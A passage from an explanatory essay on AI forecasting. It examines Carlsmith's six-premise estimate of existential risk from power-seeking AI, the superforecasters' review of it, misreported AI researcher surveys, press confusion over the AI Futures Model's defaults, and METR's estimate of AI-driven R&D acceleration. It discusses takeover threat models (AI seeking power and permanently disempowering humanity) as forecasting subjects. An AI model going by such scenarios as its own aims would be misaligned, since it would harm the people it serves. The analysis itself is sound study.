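A forecaster can also divide a question into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra had used, did this for the risk that humanity loses control of AI. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or political strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

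Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later had 21 superforecasters review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
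| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
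| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's calculation was

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He called his numbers subjective and unstable and wrote that they "should be held very lightly". His main conclusion was that the risk was disturbingly large, whatever the exact figure.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities can change their product a lot when they all go in the same direction. If Carlsmith had raised each probability by ten percentage points, capping the last at 100%, the product would have been about 13%. If he had lowered each by ten points, it would have been 1.6%. His own low and high values gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he noted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

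The six values also differ in how much thought went into them. Carlsmith discussed premises two to five at length. The 65% for the first was his own forecast of AI progress. He said it drew partly on Open Philanthropy's investigations but did not explain it in the report. He wrote of the 95% for the sixth, "I haven't thought about this one very much", so it is the closest of the six to a placeholder. Replacing it with the superforecasters' 40% would reduce his result from 5% to about 2%. Carlsmith replied that the premise was largely a matter of ethics and philosophy, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters.

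In May 2022, Carlsmith added notes to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He left the six original probabilities unchanged, so their product no longer matches his overall estimate. Many different changes to them could account for the increase, and the notes don't specify which premises he had reconsidered. A writer who gives 5% as Carlsmith's estimate therefore needs to add that it dates from 2021, and one who gives the newer figure can't cite the six original probabilities as its derivation.

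### Why multiplication can mislead

People who estimate the probability of a conclusion by multiplying the probabilities of many premises may get a number that is too low. They may hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each additional premise reduces the product. They may also fail to imagine a world in which all the earlier premises are true. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith acknowledged the danger, but pointed out that estimating the conclusion directly can produce a number that is too high, because it can hide how many things must go wrong.

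As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again produced about 5% overall. This is weak confirmation, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

The discrepancy is larger for the superforecasters, whose median for all six premises being true was 1%, while the product of their medians for the separate premises was 0.2%. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain some of this, but so could the fact that multiplying the medians of several questions does not generally give the median of each person's product. When Good Judgment asked about catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, the median was 6%. A writer could therefore attribute 0.2%, 1% or 6% to the same group, depending on the question and the calculation.

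Multiplying probabilities can make advanced AI, as well as its dangers, look unlikely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance of each step they considered necessary, from software and hardware to social and political conditions. Their probabilities ranged from 16% to 95%, and the product was 0.4%. Such results are sensitive to the estimates used. In an invented example, ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, while ten at 70% give 2.8%, nearly five times as much. A forecaster might find it hard to choose between 60% and 70% for any particular step.

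A product of conditional probabilities can also be too low because it covers only one path to the outcome. Carlsmith noted that AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, but called the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

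### The case for writing the numbers down

Carlsmith gave probabilities because he thought they communicated his views better than phrases such as "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. The comparison with the superforecasters supports him, because someone who saw only the totals, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for them, could easily conclude that they were less worried at every step. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they were more convinced than he was that people will build such systems and find it hard to make them safe. For the last three premises, their probabilities multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They disagreed mainly about whether people would contain the failures and whether a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe.

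Carlsmith also published other reviewers' probabilities and objections in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. One reader commented that the format made it easy to see where and why the reviewers' conclusions differed. The disagreement remained, however. Carlsmith said the superforecasters had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he did not move far towards theirs because he found few of their written arguments persuasive.

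*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses Carlsmith's premises to organise its discussion of the evidence, matching its own claims to them but warning that the two sets are not identical. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the reasoning behind the premises. Many people expect advanced AI to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad argues that nobody has established a version of this claim strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. If he is right, changing one of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points would not adequately address the objection.

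The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, accurately summarised the calculation, explaining that Carlsmith had assigned probabilities to six claims and computed 5%. It called the result a lower bound because catastrophe could also happen in other ways. But the result is a lower bound only for someone who accepts his six values, and the superforecasters' values give 0.2%. A reader who saw "at least 5%" without the calculation might think Carlsmith had established a minimum level of risk.

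Estimates of this kind can lose their context when cited, as in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). "P(doom)" is an informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The paper attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord a one in six probability of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. Ord's figure was a personal judgement about existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential.

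The same paper divides the risk from AI into four probabilities and notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has asked experts to estimate them. It labels its scenarios "illustrative". But one row, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, is also labelled with the name of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, because the row's total is similar to an estimate that the campaign group PauseAI lists for him. Someone who copied the row without the word "illustrative" could present four placeholders as LeCun's views.

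### What "half of AI researchers" believe

People can also misquote numbers that come from real data. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times about the future of their field. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, used the 2022 survey to claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in *Time*. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes both claims and disputes them.

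The 10% was a real median, so at least half of the people who answered that question gave 10% or more. But they were only a sample of AI researchers. AI Impacts received 738 survey responses, from 17% of the people it contacted. It randomly divided the respondents among several versions of the question, and only 162 answered the version with the 10% median.

The version with the 10% median asked about catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI. Another version asked about catastrophe caused by future AI advances in general, and its median was 5%. Loss of control is only one way for AI advances to cause a catastrophe, so a consistent person could not give it the higher probability. Different people answered the two versions, so either the wording or chance differences between the groups affected the medians. Readers who see only the 10% figure don't learn that the broader question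 had a lower median.

Harris and Tegmark also narrowed the outcome. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, the questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods warns that shortening this to "risk of extinction" can mislead, because many respondents may have had other disasters in mind.

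The objection to Harris and Tegmark was also wrong to give the response rate as 4%, which is roughly the 162 answers divided by everyone AI Impacts had contacted. Most respondents never saw that version of the question. AI Impacts explains that random assignment lets it ask more questions without biasing the answers, and that in 2023 an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%, and its medians were again 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of such advanced AI, so the result probably did not come from people already worried about the subject.

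Other writers reported the surveys accurately, including some who disliked them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the questions were framed but correctly reported that half of respondents had given 5% or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for strict limits on AI, said that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. It added that the question assumed the development of AI able to outperform humans at all tasks. The share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, so the paper cited the lowest of these figures.

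These medians are findings about what respondents answered, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk itself. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and values them mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. The wording of a question can change the answers by far more than the gap between 5% and 10%. In a separate study, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replied that researchers had observed this effect only once, and that it was unclear which form of the question produced better answers.

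## Default settings and the choice of summary figure

Anyone who publishes an interactive forecasting model has to choose its default settings. The model uses these to produce a date before a visitor changes anything. Readers can easily take that date for the publisher's forecast, even if it rests on one author's guesses.

This happened with the AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released at the end of December 2025. Visitors to its website could adjust the inputs and see how the dates changed. Lifland and Kokotajlo had each chosen their own settings, and the site used Lifland's median value for every input by default. But the newspapers that covered the model wrote mostly about Kokotajlo, the project's leader and lead author of AI 2027, whose settings gave earlier dates.

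### The newspaper reports of January 2026

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described AI 2027 as "built around the prediction that 2027 was the most likely year" for AI to automate coding. The article reported that the group's new modelling pointed to "about a three-year delay" and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) put it more simply: "Now, Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034".

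The 2034 date came from the website's opening screen, which used Lifland's settings. In January, the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which listed The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror as having implied that the default prediction was Kokotajlo's view. The group had explained at the top left of the original page that the milestones shown used Lifland's parameters. After the articles appeared, it changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters to reduce confusion.

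The correction did not list Inc under this error, although Inc made it most plainly. The Independent was more careful, attributing 2034 to the modelling and "around 2030" to Kokotajlo. But it never mentioned Lifland, and it presented a post by Kokotajlo on X as an explanation of the new study. He wrote the post in November, before the group released the model. His "around 2030" was also a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less demanding milestone than superintelligence. The group defines AGI as AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

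The 2034 figure was not Lifland's own forecast either. His median for AGI, after he adjusted for what the model left out, was January 2035. Superintelligence requires more than AGI, so his median for it could not have been earlier.

### Four summary figures

Part of the confusion arose because a forecast can be reduced to one date in several ways. The mode is the year in which the milestone is most likely to be reached. The median of the simulations is the date by which half of the model's runs have reached it. The output with median inputs comes from a single run with every input set to its median, and the website's opening screen showed this kind of figure. The all-things-considered median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, after any adjustment to the model's results.

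A small invented example shows why these figures differ. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster thinks AI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. Each has a 35% chance of taking one year, a 35% chance of taking two years and a 30% chance of taking five, and the two are independent. The total wait then has these probabilities:

| Total wait | How it arises | Probability | Probability of arrival by then |
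|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 + 1 | 12.25% | 12.25% |
| 3 years | 1 + 2 or 2 + 1 | 24.5% | 36.75% |
| 4 years | 2 + 2 | 12.25% | 49% |
| 6 years | 1 + 5 or 5 + 1 | 21% | 70% |
| 7 years | 2 + 5 or 5 + 2 | 21% | 91% |
| 10 years | 5 + 5 | 9% | 100% |

One forecaster's beliefs on a single day can produce four different dates. The most likely wait is three years, so the mode is 2029. The median for each breakthrough is two years, so the run with median inputs gives four years, or 2030. But only 49% of simulations finish within four years, and the median of the simulations is six years, or 2032. If the forecaster then adds two years because the model does not include a possible shortage of chips, the all-things-considered median is 2034.

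The run with median inputs gives an early forecast because it includes no long delay. Any single breakthrough will probably avoid a long delay, but there is a 51% chance that at least one of them takes five years. A long delay adds three years to the median time for a breakthrough, while a quick success saves only one year.

Real forecasts can be far more lopsided. AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's all-things-considered distribution for the full automation of coding, as of December 2025, had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. He therefore gave an average probability of 8% per year to the five years before the median, but less than 1% per year to the roughly 52 years after it. With a tail that long, the most likely year can easily fall well before the median.

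### How much of the delay was real

The 2027 in the scenario's title changed meaning during writing. Lifland told AXRP that it was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to the mode, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Lifland said of the date that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

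The correction gives both forecasters' earlier medians, so medians can be compared with medians. The differences in this table are calculated by treating a year without a month as the middle of that year, following the group's convention.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year, April 2025 | About 2027 | About 2027 |
| Median for AGI, April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Median for AGI, January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
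| Change in the median | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Apparent change when measured from 2027 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |

Comparing the old mode with the new median therefore makes the change in Kokotajlo's view look about one year larger and the change in Lifland's four years larger. According to AI Futures Project, The Washington Post made this comparison with Kokotajlo's date. Several papers also compared the old mode with the new model's output for median inputs. Measuring from 2027 to the 2034 shown on the opening screen gives a delay of seven years. Attributing that delay to Kokotajlo would make the change in his view look almost three times as large as it was.

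The mistake mattered much less for the automation of coding. With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the April 2025 model also gave a date in 2027, so the mode was close to the comparable output. The new model's date, December 2031, was about five years later than that, but only a little over three years later than the old model's date under exponential growth. The Independent's "three-year delay" is therefore close to the low end of the group's own comparison for coding, but it doesn't fit the superintelligence date in the newspaper's same sentence.

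Much of the real change was also already known by January. Kokotajlo had moved his median to the end of 2029 by August 2025, and it moved only about half a year between his November post and the correction. Lifland had moved from 2031 to 2033 by July, partly because of errors in the April model, and to 2035 in November after seeing early results from the new model.

Over a longer period, both men's dates had moved earlier by much more than the recent delay. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. In early 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the group reads as a median of perhaps 2050. A reader who saw only the headlines about a delay would not have known that both men still expected AGI decades sooner than they once had. By April 2026, the group had moved its dates earlier again.

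### The publisher's part and the reporters'

The reporters were mainly responsible for attributing Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. The website named Lifland, and the AI Futures Project announcement discussed the two men's forecasts under separate headings, so reporters could have found Kokotajlo's view there. Inc also wrote that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027", but AI kills almost everyone in only one of AI 2027's two endings, and that happens in 2030.

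The group bears more of the blame for the confusion between mode and median. In its correction, the group called the newspapers' comparison wrong but "tricky", because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". A careful reporter would have had to find figures that the group had not placed side by side. Kokotajlo's move to 2028 was public, and Astral Codex Ten's April 2025 launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the scenario's title gave a single year, and people saw the title far more often than the qualification.

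Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team wrote two endings partly because it worried that a single ending would make it look more confident than it was. AI 2027 had no equally visible sign of uncertainty about the date. The team later added a paragraph to the foreword to make clear that it had never been confident of 2027.

After the articles appeared, the group wrote to each publication's contact address. One replied, and it denied that its article contained an error.

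Changing the default to Kokotajlo's parameters makes the newspapers' mistake less likely, but the opening screen still shows the output of one person's settings. This may mislead readers less in Kokotajlo's case, because in December 2025 he kept the median from his version of the model as his own and only widened the range around it. He gave a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not have arrived in 2050. Lifland put the automation of coding about a year and a half later than his version of the model did, and AGI about a year and a half earlier. A writer who cited the model's output as Lifland's forecast would therefore date the automation of coding too early and AGI too late.

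### Labels on two other models

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which extends Bio Anchors to cover AI speeding up its own development, also has an interactive website, with a preset named "best guess scenario". *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's post introducing the model, labels a graph "Takeoff simulation with Tom's best-guess value for each parameter". From this caption, readers can tell whose values were used and that the graph shows a single run. One commenter on the post was similarly careful, introducing a comparison of training and running costs with "In the default settings for the model".

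Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* recommended a Monte Carlo analysis on the same site, based on 10,000 samples, as a good summary of the most plausible scenarios under the model. One version of that analysis gave a median AGI date of 2043. AI Futures Project, however, wrote that the model "predicted AGI in 2040, with the parameter settings chosen by Davidson". Both dates could be correct if 2040 came from the run with Davidson's best guesses, as the wording suggests. Someone who compared the two dates could then report a three-year delay even though Davidson had not changed his mind.

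The parameter tables for GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, have a column headed "Default". Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the model's predictions are "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts". The predictions are conditional forecasts, which means they describe what would follow if the assumptions were true.

Some of those assumptions make the default scenario more aggressive than a typical case. GATE assumes that AI will eventually automate every task and, by default, that investors are certain of this. Users can make investors uncertain, which lowers investment and slows automation and growth. The default also lets workers move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones. The only other option is that they can't move at all. Epoch AI calls neither option realistic and uses the two extremes to test how much the assumption matters, so the default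 is not an estimate of how easily people change jobs.

Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), reports that under the default settings the model immediately devotes 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and advised readers to use the results as a qualitative description of how automation might unfold.

AI Futures Project's overview of forecasting methods omitted the warning and reported that "with GATE's median parameters, it predicts AGI in 2034". That wording is better than the newspapers' because it specifies that the date comes from the median parameters, but it leaves out that Epoch AI does not offer the date as a forecast. The same year happens to appear on the AI Futures Model's opening screen, where it referred to superintelligence. A writer who saw both could easily report that two models agree.

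## One forecaster's estimate used as another's input

Forecasters also take numbers from one another. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its AI models. Five days later, AI Futures Project used METR's figures to forecast that AI would overtake human AI researchers in 2027. Getting from the benchmark scores METR analysed to that date took several judgements and assumptions.

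### What METR measured and what it guessed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

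The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that this score rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 points a year since. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

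*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so an analyst who preferred the lowest estimate could have reported that progress had hardly sped up.

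When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Most of the METR team then concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They based this on interviews and internal data as well as the index, so "about twice" is a judgement, even though it is close to the measured 1.9.

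METR also guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. The estimate applies only to the current acceleration; METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called the 80% substantially uncertain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The 80% is an informed guess, not a placeholder. METR's staff had seen internal evidence that almost nobody else outside Anthropic has seen, and they would presumably have given a different number if that evidence had been different. But nobody measured the 80%, and a writer who quotes it without the word "guess" makes it look like a result.

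### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Readers therefore know who produced the estimates, when, and roughly how, but they can't examine most of the evidence. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which is better than letting readers assume it had only the published data. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so even someone who trusts METR completely can't tell how strongly the evidence supports METR's interpretation.

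Outsiders can argue about the 1.9, because METR published its estimates of growth in the index along with the alternatives. The redactions make the 80% much harder to check. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the team's reasons for crediting AI "have been redacted". She did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Alexander could trace the main error in Bio Anchors to a source Cotra had named, but if METR has misinterpreted the redacted evidence, outsiders probably won't find the mistake.

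Earlier, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but didn't tell readers how close that estimate was to two.

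METR had some protection against pressure from Anthropic because it took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

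The blogger nostalgebraist, who had criticised Bio Anchors, proposed another cause in a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast around 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025. He asked why Anthropic's speed-up should not be the same one-time gain arriving later, since nobody had credited OpenAI's to AI agents.

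Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, seemingly because of reasoning models. This supports what nostalgebraist wrote about the first speed-up, but doesn't show that Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause. If both had the same cause, AI's share would be much lower than 80%, and there would be less reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

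In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the speed-up was likely caused in part by more computing power for experiments. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, but a company can also use computation to test ideas before a large training run. Tadepalli had written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, but later grew less comfortable with that position.

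A third possibility is that one unusually strong generation of models raised the whole curve. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted quite well. The commenter agreed that METR had ruled out a jump alone. METR may have evidence against all three explanations, but the published data do not settle the question.

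### From 80% to a 1.7-fold speed-up

From METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold relative to its historical pace. Two simple calculations come close to this number, though neither is necessarily the one they used. One takes 80% of the extra growth in the index:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The other starts from METR's broader judgement of a doubling and takes 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, on which speed-ups from different causes multiply:

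2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The result here depends heavily on the inputs and little on the method. This table applies the logarithmic calculation to METR's central figure and to 1.3 and 3, figures that would not have surprised METR. It also shows the results if AI accounts for half of the acceleration or all of it.

| Overall speed-up | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
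| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3 |

Even if the 80% is exactly right, AI could be speeding up progress by a quarter, or it could be more than doubling it. With dprkay's slope of 1.63, the same calculation gives about 1.5.

Lifland and colleagues also applied the estimate more broadly than METR had. METR had estimated progress on well-specified tasks and considered the link to broader capability uncertain. Lifland and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was making "AI progress" about twice as fast, and used the result in a model of AI progress in general. This requires the structural assumption that progress on tasks with checkable answers can stand in for progress on other tasks. They kept METR's other main caveats by giving the range from 1.3 to 3, writing that METR had "guessed" the 80%, and introducing the implication with "If they're right".

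### From 1.7 to a date in 2027

In August, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. In their update, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's parameter ranges but selected only the simulations that matched the new estimate. From these they forecast when there would be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The median date was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2-fold in May 2026, the median moved later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

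Selecting runs that match an observation is a standard way to update a model. But METR's range was wide, and selecting on 1.7 treats the figure as if someone had observed it. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% probability to a fast world and 96% to a slow one, and thinks a report like METR's would be ten times as likely in the fast world. The probability of the fast world is then

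(0.04 × 10) ÷ (0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 1) ≈ 29%

If the report were a hundred times as likely in the fast world, the result would be 81%. Keeping only the fast runs makes it 100%. But the forecaster might reasonably go above 29%, because the surprise is also a reason to doubt the model that produced the 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but could not reach strong conclusions about them.

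They also used simpler methods:

| Method | Main input | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, selected runs | 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the extra speed-up from each point on a capability index | Index scores and reported or assumed past speed-ups | July or December 2027 |
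| Extrapolation of automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of labour uplift | Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

In a sixth method, a toy model by Tom Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

The simpler methods support the forecast. Someone who rejects the 80% can still extrapolate Anthropic's automation graph and get late 2027. Several also leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would bring the dates forward. But the six methods aren't fully independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic and others on the same estimate of recent progress.

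Workers' own reports are particularly weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the company's best internal model sped up their work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a May review of a different Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and wording, and noted that earlier research found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Lifland and colleagues warned that the self-reports might be too optimistic.

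Cotra used METR's doubling to calculate how much faster researchers must be working. She estimated that better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. She then assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that number, or 4 to 9. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she suggested about 10, and remarked that this matched the reported 12 surprisingly well.

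The match depends on Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour mattered half as much as computing power, the first step would use a cube instead of a square and give 8 to 27. If it mattered twice as much, the result would be about 3 to 5. Cotra described her estimate as very uncertain, but someone who quoted only the 10 and the 12 could present them as a calculation and a measurement that agree.

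In the November update, all six authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecasts. Tadepalli objected that the report is about automating AI research and has no bearing on how quickly AI would then surpass experts in other fields, where progress may depend on collecting new data. Even a perfect measurement of Anthropic's speed-up would not settle that question.

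### How other writers reported METR's figures

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is easy to confuse with the looser range of 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the old rate, "CI ~1.3x-3x". "CI" stands for confidence interval, which an analyst calculates from data with a stated method and confidence level. METR's 1.3 and 3 were figures that would not have surprised its staff, and they had no such level. A reader who took the range for a 95% interval would think METR had nearly ruled out anything below 1.3, although one of its own analyses gave 1.1.

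Mowshowitz did mention "wide uncertainty" and explained that METR had relied mostly on redacted information, so the mistake was in the label rather than the overall account. The same article also contains a different 1.7, an earlier estimate from an Anthropic system card of how much faster the index was growing. That estimate rose to 1.9 once new internal models were included. AI Futures Project's 1.7 is the part of the speed-up in overall progress that it attributes to AI. Because the two figures measure different things, the match between them doesn't confirm either.

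The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the pace as around twice that of a year ago, without a range or the limit to well-specified tasks. Specialists close to the subject also made small mistakes. Cotra, for example, described the comparison period as the previous twelve months, when METR had used the 19 months from March 2024. The most careful treatment of the 80% was in a popular Chinese-language article from 凤凰网, which told readers that the figure was a subjective estimate, quoted METR's "We guess" in English and said that the judgement was very uncertain.

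### When forecasts agree

After METR published its report, many people brought their forecasts forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected the new views of AI Futures Project, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others. To the extent that these forecasts rely on METR's report, an error in the report would carry into all of them, so they are not separate reasons to expect advanced AI soon.

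The same problem arises when one group uses several methods, as AI Futures Project did in August when its three forecasts for the automation of coding agreed. The group had acknowledged the risk of unconscious bias, but the three methods also shared a model. Lifland and colleagues used each method to set the same quantity, the effective compute needed to automate coding, so any error elsewhere in the model could affect all three dates. They nevertheless wrote that better modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised them, and their November dates were a large revision despite the agreement in August. Whether the new dates are better is still unknown.

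Forecasters also influence one another directly. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post about METR's report. Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the original AI 2027 timelines forecast with Lifland, has since measured time horizons at METR. METR's *Notes* describe a February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa that forecasts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model, so similar dates from the two models would not be independent confirmation. Such contact helps forecasters find errors in each other's work, but it also makes their agreement less informative.

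The published forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland show how hard it is to tell whether one forecaster has deferred to another. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. One may have deferred to the other, but both had also seen new METR data and shortened their estimates of the doubling time. In January their medians for AGI were still about four years apart, so neither was simply copying the other.

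A short calculation shows how much correlation matters. Suppose there are *n* forecasts, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ years, and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. A share ρ of each forecast's error variance, which is the square of its typical error, then comes from a part that all the forecasts have in common. Averaging reduces the rest but leaves the common part untouched, so the variance of the average is

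σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

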